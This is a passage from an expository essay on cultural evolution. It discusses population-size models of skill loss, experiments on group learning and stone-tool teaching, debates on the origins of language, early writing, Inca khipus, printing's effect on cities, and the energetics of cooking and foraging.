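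Henrich's original paper already allowed for this. If a share *p* of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents, he multiplies the whole formula by *p*. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number of learners stays the same. That number is unchanged only because, in the formula, children copy their parents with no average loss of skill. If they lost as much as other learners do, only those who copied the expert would help maintain the skill. A population in which half the learners copied their parents would then need roughly twice as many learners overall.

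The critical number is even more sensitive to the assumed distribution of skill. Vaesen had earlier replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve and found that larger populations still did better, though by less. Henrich and colleagues note this result and consider the difference unimportant in a conceptual model. But if the results of copying follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation as in the example above, the easy skill needs about 2,000 learners instead of 83, and the hard one needs well over 100 million instead of 1,670, because exceptionally good results are much rarer on a bell curve.

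Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution because the highest values in repeated samples tend towards it. That reasoning applies to the best learners, but the critical number depends on how the results of all learners vary, which researchers would need to measure for each skill. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that later empirical work found the Gumbel distribution a reasonable approximation, though this has also been controversial. We can therefore conclude fairly safely from the model that more learners help, but not that any particular skill needed 1,000 or 10,000 of them.

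Real people may also have more ways to respond to a decline than the model includes. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group of fishers whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90 after disease strikes. The fishers could practise more, trade more, or accept the smaller catch because they have fewer mouths to feed, so they wouldn't necessarily switch to a simpler method.

The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich defines a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead defined complexity by how strongly the parts of a technology depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues point out that even this model gives a result like Henrich's original result when learners copy the best person.

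### Evidence from living and past societies

An earlier critic, the anthropologist Dwight Read, thought the main problem was that such models plainly contradict the data on hunter-gatherers' tools. He argued this in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a rejoinder to Henrich's 2006 defence. The data are mixed. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, such as mobility or the risk of food shortage, and two of the eight support the theory.

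In one, the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that those with larger populations had both more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Mark Collard, who led this study, also co-wrote the critique with Vaesen.

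The other six studies found no effect of population size after accounting for other causes. In four of them, toolkits were related only to environmental risk, perhaps because people made more specialised tools where a failed hunt was more dangerous. Some of the six studies use the same data, so their results are not all independent.

Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies rely on census counts of one named group, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares information. A band of 200 people who regularly meet their neighbours may draw on the knowledge of thousands. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, and it applies equally to positive results based on census numbers. Another problem with the positive results is that larger societies tend to have more specialists, who get better through practice, and neither study controlled for this.

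Derex and Mesoudi suggest that risk affects which tools people need, while population size limits which tools they can maintain. If so, small, isolated groups should rarely have complex toolkits, but large groups may have simple ones if they don't need anything better. A plain correlation between population size and tools could easily fail to show this pattern.

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas tried to explain why the art, ornaments and complex tools of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, appeared at different times in different regions. They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached a possible critical value, the population density of Europe at the start of that period. Vaesen and colleagues reply that newer genetic estimates show the African population shrinking at the relevant time, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and the European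 one at a historic low. Henrich and colleagues answer that in genetic data, a change in population size is easily confused with a change in how much groups mix. Powell and his co-authors had therefore trusted the estimates only where populations seemed well mixed. Even so, genetic data are a weak basis for either side's case.

Walker, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, model an innovation such as rock art like an infectious disease. Communities that have the skill pass it on to communities that don't, and sometimes lose it, for instance when their only artists die. The skill survives in the long run only if communities meet often enough to replace these losses. They assume that the rate of meeting is proportional to the square root of population density. The minimum density at which the skill survives is then the square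 of the ratio of the loss rate to the transmission rate, so a skill that communities lose half as often can survive at a quarter of the density.

Walker and colleagues compared 119 dated rock art sites with estimates of ancient population density based on climate and genetics. The critical density that best fits the data is about 12 people per 100 square kilometres, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 17. Only 6 of the 119 sites (about 5 per cent) fall below it, compared with over 40 per cent of the places and times without recorded rock art. When they kept only the 37 sites with the most reliable dates and estimated the critical density again, all 37 were above it.

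The threshold model fits the full data better than a model in which rock art simply becomes more common as population density rises. This is stronger evidence for a critical population density than a simple correlation would be. Outside Australia and south-western Europe, however, the two models fit about equally well. The data also include almost nothing from large areas such as Central Africa and South-East Asia, and the population densities are estimates from a model.

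Even if these critical values are real, each applies to a particular skill or practice, and no single population size is critical for culture as a whole. Population also depends on technology, because better tools can feed more people, so a correlation between the two doesn't show which came first. The economist Michael Kremer examined the feedback between them by comparing isolated landmasses.

### Experiments with groups

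Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the size of each group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets after watching a demonstration. In larger groups, the tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and the group was more likely to keep making both kinds. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, in which larger groups did better, on tasks that included knot-tying and image editing.

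Most of these experiments support the general idea better than they support Henrich's model. They usually let participants combine what they learned from several people, whereas learners in the model copy one expert. In at least one experiment, participants were unlikely to lose a skill, so it couldn't test whether larger groups help prevent that loss.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite. They had chains of participants make and throw paper planes, with each person learning from one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances increased over the generations only when people learned from a single predecessor. Derex and Mesoudi point out that participants couldn't choose whom to learn from. Participants had to spend a minute and a half on each predecessor, in random order, so those with four had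 more to take in and couldn't concentrate on the best.

Larger groups produced more varied planes, including better ones, but their members failed to use them. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues accept that cues such as prestige, which they had excluded to isolate the effect of group size, might have helped the larger groups. Their result is therefore compatible with Henrich's model, in which larger populations help only because learners can identify the most skilled person. But it counts against the claim that more people always means faster progress.

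### When partial contact is better

Muthukrishna and Henrich use the term "collective brain" for a population whose members innovate by learning from one another and recombining their ideas. Its effective size depends on how much contact its members have, as well as how many there are. Derex and Mesoudi cite estimates that a hunter-gatherer interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex in a lifetime, compared with about 20 other males for a male chimpanzee. If these were the whole pools of learners and β were 1 in both, then under Henrich's formula chimpanzees could maintain skills with an α of up to 3.6 and humans up to 6.3, even if both species copied equally well.

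In Henrich's model, more contact always helps because it adds learners. This is no longer true when people can combine different inventions. If two villages start with the same canoe and meet every week, both will probably adopt whichever improvement appears first, perhaps a better sail, and then work on sails. If they rarely meet, one may develop the sail and the other an outrigger, a float that stops the canoe from capsizing. When they do meet, they can build a canoe with both.

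Derex and Boyd tested this idea in a 2016 experiment. Participants could improve a technology step by step along one of several paths, and could also combine the results of different paths. Earlier choices limited later ones. People in fully connected groups tended to converge on similar solutions, which left them less to combine, and they innovated more slowly than people in partially connected groups. Later models also suggest that innovation is fastest at an intermediate level of contact. Groups with very little contact lose skills because too few people can demonstrate them, while groups with too much contact lose variety.

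The best amount of contact probably depends on the skill. Participants in the experiments usually received accurate information about other groups' solutions and could adopt the best one at once, whereas a visitor who sees an unfamiliar canoe for an afternoon learns far less. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may be better for skills that are hard to learn, because people need several demonstrations and attempts, while sparse networks may be better for things that are easy to copy and judge.

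Living hunter-gatherers form families within camps and camps within wider networks. Simulations based on these networks suggest that this structure could speed up innovation by keeping several traditions alive at once. But researchers mapped the networks using interviews and data on who spends time near whom, and people don't share everything with those around them. In one group, people shared knowledge of medicinal plants mainly with spouses and relatives, but shared knowledge of other useful plants much more widely. Rivalry or the lack of a common language can also stop people in different groups from sharing what they know.

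## Spoken language and writing

Language helps people copy one another's skills more accurately. In Henrich's model, a group that copies more accurately needs fewer learners to keep a difficult skill. Writing and printing later let people learn from others they had never met.

### What language adds to imitation

An apprentice who can only watch a toolmaker learns from what happens in front of her. If they can talk, he can also tell her about a flint outcrop two days' walk away, or about a core that shattered last winter because it had frozen, so she can avoid a mistake she never saw.

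Speakers can also combine words. With 20 verbs and 50 nouns, they can form nearly 50,000 instructions like "scrape the hide with the flake". They can put phrases inside other phrases, as in "the flake that your uncle struck from the stone we found", so the number of possible instructions has no fixed limit.

Language also helps people correct errors. Someone who learns by watching can't easily tell which parts of a movement matter, and may carefully copy a mistake. With language, a teacher can tell her to strike the stone nearer the edge, and she can ask why.

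Strangers who share a language can make agreements about the future. For example, one group can promise to bring salt at the next full moon in exchange for axe stone, an offer that would be very hard to convey by demonstration. But people can also lie about things their listeners can't see. *Why language really is not a communication system* points out that language offers many opportunities for cheating, so it is useful for communication only if speakers are reasonably honest. People therefore also need a reason to keep their agreements, such as protecting their reputation.

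### Learning to make stone tools

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) measured how much talking helps people learn a very old skill in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*. They had 184 students make Oldowan-style flakes by striking a flint core with a granite hammerstone. Each student had five minutes to learn, made as many good flakes as possible from a single core, and then tutored the next student in a chain. The first tutor was a trained experimenter.

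Each student learned in one of five ways. Some saw only the tutor's finished flakes, and others watched the tutor at work. In basic teaching, the tutor could also slow down, turn to give a better view, and adjust the student's grip. In gestural teaching, the tutor and student could use any gestures they liked, and in verbal teaching they could talk as well.

| First student in each chain | Flakes only | Watching | Basic teaching | Gestures | Speech |
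|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Chance that a blow produced a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Watching a toolmaker helped very little, perhaps because the blow is too fast for a beginner to see what matters. Speech helped most. Morgan and colleagues think this was partly because of labels such as "platform angle", the angle of the edge that the hammerstone strikes. A label draws attention to one part of the task, and pupils can use it again when they teach others.

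But the advantage was gone by the fifth student, when performance was similar in all five conditions. Students soon stopped passing on correct advice about the platform angle, although advice about where to strike survived longer. Morgan and colleagues suspect that practice between lessons would have preserved more of the skill, since real knappers train for years. They also accept that with enough time the five groups might have ended up equally good.

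*Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* objects that each condition included only six to eight lessons from a trained tutor, and questions whether speech added much to gesture. The share of usable flakes supports this doubt, because nearly all the improvement came with basic teaching, which involved neither gesture nor speech. But even the students taught without speech had grown up with language, so they may have gestured better than a species without language could.

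Morgan and colleagues use their results to explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for some 700,000 years (over a million by Key's dates) before handaxes appeared. If toolmakers learned mainly by watching, they may have lost improvements faster than they could spread them. Handaxes may have required teaching, and possibly a simple form of language. But *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* concludes that early flakes are no longer clear evidence that toolmakers passed on know-how. If each toolmaker could work out the technique alone, Oldowan tools would have created little need for teaching or language. The experiment by Morgan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that speech speeds up learning, but much weaker evidence about when speech began.

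### Thought or communication

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky think language began as a tool of thought and people only later used it to communicate. They define its core as a single operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, Merge joins "the" and "flake", then joins "strike" to the result to form "strike the flake". Repeating the operation produces structures of any length.

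*How Could Language Have Evolved?*, an essay by Johan Bolhuis and co-authors, argues that most of what language requires is much older than humans. For instance, other mammals may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*. Humans only needed to add Merge, word-like concepts and a way to express the results. On this view, the first person with Merge could have benefited from better planning and reasoning even with nobody to talk to.

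Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, collect evidence against the view that thinking requires language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can barely produce or understand sentences but still do mathematics, solve logic problems and work out what others believe. If thinking required language, they should have lost these abilities too. Bolhuis and co-authors quote Darwin's claim that complex thought is no more possible without words than a long calculation is without figures. These patients weaken the comparison, because they can still use figures after losing most of their language.

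Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds when people listen, read, speak or write, but barely responds when they do mathematics or read computer code. Good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability although they process words and sentences almost normally.

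Adults with aphasia learned to think while they still had language, so studying them can't show whether children need language to learn to think. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign are a better test, since some spend years with almost no language. They can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Teaching young children a word such as "same" can help them compare things. Language therefore doesn't seem necessary for complex thought, but it probably helps thought develop, partly because children learn so much from what others tell them.

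Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages look like efficient codes for communication. Common words tend to be short. In data from 37 languages, speakers keep related words closer together than they would by chance, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Some of these features would also make it easier to talk to oneself, as Fedorenko and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Ambiguity is a better test, because both sides have used it as evidence. Chomsky argues that a system for communication would avoid words with several meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that context usually makes the meaning clear, so speakers can save effort by reusing short words. They add that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us, so ambiguity would be odd in a language designed for thinking.

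In the rejoinder *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself, rather than merely expressing them. If so, people without language should be unable to do some kinds of thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that researchers may yet find such a kind of thinking, but the tasks tested so far haven't revealed any.

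The evidence about the origins of language is much weaker. Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claim about them, because a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. The question may matter less than it seems for the growth of technology. A thought that a person never shares is lost when they die, so even the language Berwick and Chomsky describe could add to accumulated culture only once people began to share it.

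### How a language becomes structured

Speakers can combine words only if the parts keep their meanings from one combination to the next. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether such a system could arise without anyone designing it. They invented an "alien" language with random labels for 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. Each participant studied 14 pictures with their labels and then typed labels for all 27. These answers became the language that the next person learned, in four chains of ten people each.

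The labels started out random, so early participants couldn't infer the labels for pictures they hadn't studied and made many errors. Errors that followed a pattern were easier to learn and tended to survive. After ten people, the number of different words had fallen from 27 to between 2 and 5. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called *tuge*, everything that spiralled was called *poi*, and bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Some of the later participants reproduced their predecessor's language perfectly, including labels they had never seen.

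These languages were easy to learn but would have been poor for communication, because so many pictures shared a word. In a second experiment, Kirby and colleagues removed duplicates, so nobody studied the same word for two pictures. The final languages then had between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, the words ended up with separate parts for colour, shape and motion, with one exception. Someone who knows the nine parts can name all 27 pictures, apart from that exception.

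The participants believed they were only copying the language and didn't know that anyone had removed duplicates. But they were all university students who already spoke languages with this kind of structure. Kirby and colleagues reply that similar students produced different structures in the two experiments, so their native language can't be the whole explanation. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* reports that structure also emerged in a similar experiment with animals that have no language.

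Repeated learning can therefore produce some of the structure of language, which leaves less for genes to explain. But the people in these experiments are already willing to learn labels for things, so the experiments don't explain why our ancestors started doing so.

### Sudden or gradual origins

Supporters of a sudden origin argue that Merge is so simple that a single mutation could have produced it. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, they place this event between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely around 80,000. Berwick and Chomsky think that language was internal at first and that people connected it to speech later. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* also favours a late and sudden origin, but finds these two stages odd in a theory that aims to assume as little as possible.

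Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, object that an operation can be simple to describe and still have taken many steps to evolve. In their reply, Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, agree that language as a whole evolved in many steps but see no reason to divide Merge itself into smaller ones. Even if they are right about Merge, a brain might have needed several mutations before it could perform even such a simple operation. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* compares the possibilities mathematically and finds several mutations of moderate effect more likely than one with an enormous effect.

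Supporters of a gradual origin usually give earlier dates. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, thinks language evolved over millions of years, mainly for communication. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make such speech about half a million years old. *The origins of language in teaching* suggests why learned words might have replaced inborn calls. Learned words would have benefited people if what they needed to communicate changed too fast for genes to keep up, as their tools and ways of finding food may have.

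*Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) uses genetics to argue that the capacity for language is at least as old as the earliest known split among living human populations. This split separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else. All human populations have language, and their languages have similar kinds of structure. If the capacity had evolved after the split, Miyagawa and colleagues reason, some people today would lack language or communicate in a fundamentally different way.

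Estimates of the date of the split from 15 genetic studies range from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. The medians suggest about 135,000 years ago, plus or minus 20,000. DNA inherited only from mothers gives a later date, about 110,000 years ago.

The argument assumes that the capacity didn't spread between populations after they separated. People from different populations can still have children together, so a useful gene could have spread between them later. The result also gives only the latest possible date, so it is compatible with Dediu and Levinson's proposal of half a million years. It is harder to reconcile with a single mutation 80,000 years ago, when the populations had apparently been separate for about 55,000 years. One way around this, which Miyagawa and colleagues discuss, is that the capacity was older but people at first used it only for thought. Separated populations would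 then have had to start speaking independently or learn to do so from one another.

Miyagawa and colleagues go on to suggest that language triggered the spread of engraved ochre, shell ornaments and other symbolic objects about 100,000 years ago. Such objects are an unreliable guide to language, for several reasons:

- *The mystery of language evolution* points out that even complex tools, controlled fire and simple burials reveal nothing direct about grammar.
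- Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies. Either they had language or people can do these things without it.
- Some archaeologists once linked language to the art that flourished about 40,000 years ago. As *What is human language, when did it evolve* objects, the evidence is mainly European, and by then people had long since left Africa for other parts of the world.
- A lack of symbolic objects proves little, since Stibbard-Hawkes showed that even some recent foragers would leave few behind.

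Population density could also explain why these objects became common, as Walker and colleagues suggest for rock art. Even if language began only 40,000 years ago, that was long before farming, so language alone can't explain why farming began when it did.

### From clay tokens to writing

A society without records can keep only what its living members remember. Writing stores information outside anyone's memory, so a clerk can check a debt years later, and a stranger can read the record without meeting the person who made it.

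The earliest known writing, from the city of Uruk in southern Iraq, developed from accounting. From about 8000 BC, people in the Near East made small clay tokens in shapes such as cones, spheres and discs. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat argued that each shape stood for a quantity of a particular product, so that someone recording five jars of oil needed five tokens. In the fourth millennium BC, officials began to seal tokens inside hollow clay balls. Nobody could check the contents without breaking the ball, so some officials also pressed the tokens into the surface before it dried. The marks held the same information as the tokens, so a flat tablet with marks could replace the ball and its tokens.

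By about 3300 BC, scribes at Uruk were writing numerals next to separate signs for goods. They could write the sign for a jar of oil once beside the number five, instead of repeating it five times. Most of the early tablets are accounts, and many of the others are word lists for training scribes. Scribes later came closer to recording speech by using signs for their sounds. The Sumerian word for "arrow", *ti*, sounded like the word for "life", so the same sign could stand for both. Connected texts such as hymns became common only several centuries later.

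Scholars dispute parts of this account. The marks on clay balls are a plausible origin for the numerals, but many early signs for goods don't resemble any known token, and some tokens may have had nothing to do with accounting. People also used tokens for more than 4,000 years before anyone wrote, so tokens alone weren't enough to produce writing. By the time writing appeared, Uruk was already a large settlement with institutions that managed grain, animals and labour. Its growth probably created a need for better records, which may then have helped it grow further.

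### The Inca state

The Incas are the best-known test of whether a large state needs writing. Between about 1400 and 1532 they ruled some 4,000 kilometres of the Andes and a population that many estimates put above 10 million. They had no script on clay, stone or paper, and their officials kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords hanging from a thicker main cord.

In *Knot Just Numbers*, Medrano (2021) explains how a khipu records numbers. To write 2,035, the maker tied two simple knots near the main cord for the thousands, left a gap for the hundreds, tied three simple knots for the tens, and finished with a long knot of five turns for the ones. The historian L. Leland Locke worked out this system in 1912, drawing attention to a khipu on which some cords gave the totals of others.

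At Puruchuco, near Lima, archaeologists found more than 20 khipus in an urn under a floor. Six of them form a three-level hierarchy, in which the numbers on lower khipus add up to those on higher ones. Local officials may have reported totals to regional officials this way. At Inkawasi, a storage site on the coast, khipus lay beside chilli peppers, beans and peanuts. Some of these khipus record repeated subtractions of 15, such as 206 − 15 = 191. Researchers disagree about whether the 15 was a kind of tax or seed set aside for planting.

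It is less clear whether khipus recorded anything like speech. Besides their knots, khipus vary in the colour of the cords, the direction of the twist and the way the cords are attached. Some of these differences probably carried meaning, but nobody can yet read them reliably. The traditional view, according to Discover's *The Inka Empire Recorded Their World In Knotted Cords Called Khipu*, is that khipus were memory aids whose numbers anyone could read, though only the maker would know what they counted. The hierarchy at Puruchuco is hard to reconcile with this view, because officials at different levels must have understood the same records. In 2025 the University of St Andrews reported that commoners used khipus too.

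In the Peruvian village of San Juan de Collata, the anthropologist Sabine Hyland examined khipus that local people describe as letters about warfare. The khipus contain 95 different symbols, about as many as a script that mixes signs for words and syllables might have. But the khipus date from the eighteenth century, long after the Spanish had brought the alphabet, so they may not resemble what Inca officials used.

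Smarthistory's *The Inka khipu* defines writing as the graphic representation of a spoken language. If Inca khipus meet this definition, the Incas had writing. If khipus recorded only numbers and categories, a state of perhaps 10 million people managed without it. Either way, the Incas had durable records that different officials could use. A large state may therefore not need writing in this strict sense, but the Inca case is no evidence that a state could grow so large on memory alone. This fits Shin and colleagues' suggestion that a state's ability to handle information can limit its size.

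### Printing

Printing made it much cheaper to copy what people had written. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) tested whether European cities with early presses grew faster in population, because historical income records are too sparse for most cities.

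Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that didn't, allowing for factors such as size, location and universities. The cities with presses hadn't grown significantly faster than the others in the fifteenth century, but by 1600 they were about 21 per cent larger than they would have been if they had grown at the others' rate.

Printers may have chosen cities with good prospects. To address this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. The method for casting metal type was a trade secret for decades, and most early printers had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz was related to city growth after 1500 but not before, and distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg had no significant effect in the same test.

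The estimated effect of a press with this method is 78 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 per cent to over 200 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Dittmar also acknowledges that the estimate would be too high if the cities near Mainz were the ones that stood to gain most from printing.

Nearly all the benefit of early presses went to ports. The effect in inland cities was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar attributes this to printed manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts, skills that were most useful where water transport made trade cheap. A follow-up by Dittmar and Seabold found that cities grew more where printers produced more business education. However, the result for ports is based on only 16 ports with early presses and 29 without.

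Faster growth in some cities doesn't show that Europe as a whole grew faster. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and some of the printing cities' gains may have been losses elsewhere. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Dittmar cites, found no rise in overall productivity from printing. The printing cities' advantage was also smaller in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and no longer statistically significant. Printing probably helped some cities to grow, but there is little evidence that it was a threshold after which the growth rate stayed higher.

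## Energy from fire to coal

People need energy to use what they know. A potter who knows how to fire a kiln still needs fuel, and a farmer who knows how to drain a marsh still needs enough food to dig the ditches. In *Social Development*, the historian Ian Morris (2010) defines energy capture as all the energy people take from their environment, including food, animal feed, fuel, wind and water power, and raw materials such as timber.

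Power is the rate at which a body or machine uses or delivers energy. One watt is one joule per second. A diet of 2,000 kilocalories (food "calories") a day comes to about 97 watts.

| Source | Typical power |
|---|---|
| Adult at rest | 80 watts, given off as heat |
| Adult doing steady manual work | 75 watts of useful work |
| Ox | 300–400 watts of useful work |
| Horse | 500–750 watts of useful work |
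| Medieval waterwheel | 2,000–4,000 watts of useful work |
| Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 | About 4,000 watts of useful work |

A labourer who delivers 75 watts burns roughly 400 watts of food energy, because muscles turn most of it into heat. Newcomen's engine was far more wasteful, turning less than 1 per cent of the energy in its coal into work. It was no more powerful than a good waterwheel, but it could run anywhere with enough coal.

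Morris estimates that foragers in south-west Asia around 14,000 BC captured about 190 watts each, and that Americans in 2000 captured about 11,000. Fire was people's first large source of energy outside their own bodies, and it may also have changed the human body.

### Cooking and the brain

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking made large brains possible. On this view, cooked food yields more usable energy than the same food raw. It is also easier to digest, so people who cooked could manage with smaller guts, which left more energy for the brain. Wrangham links these changes to *Homo erectus*, which would mean people were cooking nearly 2 million years ago.

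Rachel Carmody, Wrangham and colleagues tested the claim about energy on mice in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet* (2016). They fed 24 mice either beef or sweet potato, raw or cooked, for five days. Mice with unlimited cooked food ate fewer calories than mice with unlimited raw food, yet they kept their weight while the others lost it. This matched the team's earlier finding that cooking increases the net energy mice get from each gram of these foods. But some mice received restricted cooked rations, making six diets in all, so there can have been only about four mice on each.

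Another experiment found no such benefit for meat. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* reports that mice eating similar amounts of raw or cooked meat for four days had similar changes in weight. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) calls the mouse results on meat inconclusive and adds that meat roasted over an open fire loses fat, which the experiments deliberately excluded. It argues that people first used fire mainly to preserve meat and protect it from other animals.

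The evidence for starchy plants is better. Cooking does make tubers and seeds more digestible, according to the 2025 paper, which cites an improvement of 14 to 23 per cent for starch. If starch provided half of a 2,400-kilocalorie diet, cooking it would add about 170 to 280 kilocalories a day. A human brain uses around 350 kilocalories a day, and a brain the size of a chimpanzee's uses about a third of that. Cooking starch could by itself have supplied most of the difference. Whether it did depends on how many tubers early humans ate, which nobody knows.

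The claim about guts comes from the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. According to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with relatively large brains don't use more energy at rest, so they must save energy elsewhere. Human guts are smaller than expected for a primate of our size, which saves about as much energy as our larger brains add.

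*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, and found no general trade-off between brain size and gut size after allowing for lean body mass. The usual trade-off in mammals is between brain size and fat reserves, according to *Big brains explained* (Potts, 2011).

This removes most of the support for a direct exchange of guts for brains, but such an exchange could still have happened in humans. Humans are an exception to the rule about fat, since they have both larger brains and more fat than other apes. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello says that several changes may have contributed, including smaller guts, more body fat and a different way of moving. In National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*, Isler suggests that our ancestors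 also saved energy by growing more slowly and walking on two legs.

### The age of fire

The dates are a more serious problem for Wrangham. Brains began to grow at least a million years before the first reasonably firm evidence of controlled fire, and even the disputed traces from 1.5 million years ago are too late. Earlier fires may have left no trace. The archaeologist Sarah Hlubik told Scientific American that ash and charcoal are so light that much of the evidence disappears. But the cooking hypothesis would still depend on several hundred thousand years of fires that nobody has found. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution* also calculates that early humans could have fed a large brain on raw food by foraging five to six hours a day.

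In December 2025 archaeologists reported in Nature that people at Barnham, in eastern England, were making fire more than 400,000 years ago. Nature Asia describes three kinds of evidence: sediment heated about 415,000 years ago, flint handaxes cracked by fire, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that produces sparks when struck. The heated sediment and handaxes show only that there was a fire. The evidence that people lit it is the pyrite, which is rare in the region. Nick Ashton, one of the archaeologists, says in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025) that in 36 years of work in the area the team had found pyrite only beside the burnt material. Two fragments are not many, but they are unlikely to have ended up there by chance.

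The previous oldest evidence for lighting fires was about 50,000 years old and came from Neanderthal sites in France. People who can strike sparks can cook almost every day, while those who depend on wildfires must keep a fire alive through rain and travel or go without. The evidence from Barnham therefore makes it plausible that people cooked regularly while brains were still growing, but fire-making there came at least 1.4 million years too late to explain why brains started growing. The fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals, so *Homo sapiens* may have inherited the skill or learned it from others. People could make fire some 400,000 years before anyone farmed.

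### Energy gained per hour

Early humans could also have fed larger brains by finding more food. Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (2021), compared wild apes with two human groups: the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt and gather, and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who also clear and plant small fields. They used a portable breath analyser to measure how much energy people used in tasks such as digging and chopping. They combined these measurements with records of how people spent their time and how much food they brought home, then compared the results with published data on other foragers and small-scale farmers.

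| | Great apes | Hunter-gatherers | Small-scale farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spent getting food, kcal per day | 76–293 | 474 (Hadza women), 709 (Hadza men) | 253 (Tsimane women), 603 (Tsimane men) |
| Hours spent getting food per day | 7–8 | 4.5 on average | 4.1 on average |
| Food energy gained, kcal per hour | About 220 (male chimpanzee) | 729 on average | 2,162 on average |

The chimpanzee figure comes from dividing the 1,675 kilocalories a day that Kraft's supplementary tables list for a wild male by seven and a half hours.

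Humans got about 5 to 16 kilocalories for each one they spent, and apes about 8 to 16, although Kraft and colleagues had expected tools and efficient walking to make humans more efficient than apes. Humans work harder for a shorter time and get much more food. A Hadza man of 40 produces about twice the energy he uses, and an adult male chimpanzee would have to forage for over 14 hours a day to match that surplus. The surplus feeds children during their long years of learning. It also makes failure less dangerous, since someone who returns with nothing can eat what others have brought. Kraft and colleagues suggest that shorter foraging gave people more time to learn from one another.

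This helps explain how humans could have had enough energy for larger brains without much smaller guts. It doesn't really conflict with the cooking hypothesis, because the study didn't measure the energy used in digestion, and reducing that energy use is one of the main benefits of cooking. The Hadza and Tsimane are also modern people with modern skills, so their results can't show when the human pattern began.

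Farmers' advantage over foragers is less certain than the averages suggest. The farming average comes from ten societies, whose results range from 439 to 6,834 kilocalories an hour. The median is only about 1,320, and the three highest figures come from one earlier study. Many of these farmers also had metal tools such as machetes, which the first farmers lacked.

*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* finds that foragers' bodies probably need no more energy a day than those of people in Western countries, although traditional farmers' bodies need somewhat more. Almost all the later growth in energy use therefore took place outside the body. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that hunter-gatherers use less than 5 times as much energy outside their bodies as inside them, while people in highly industrialised societies use more than 90 times as much.

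### The limit set by land

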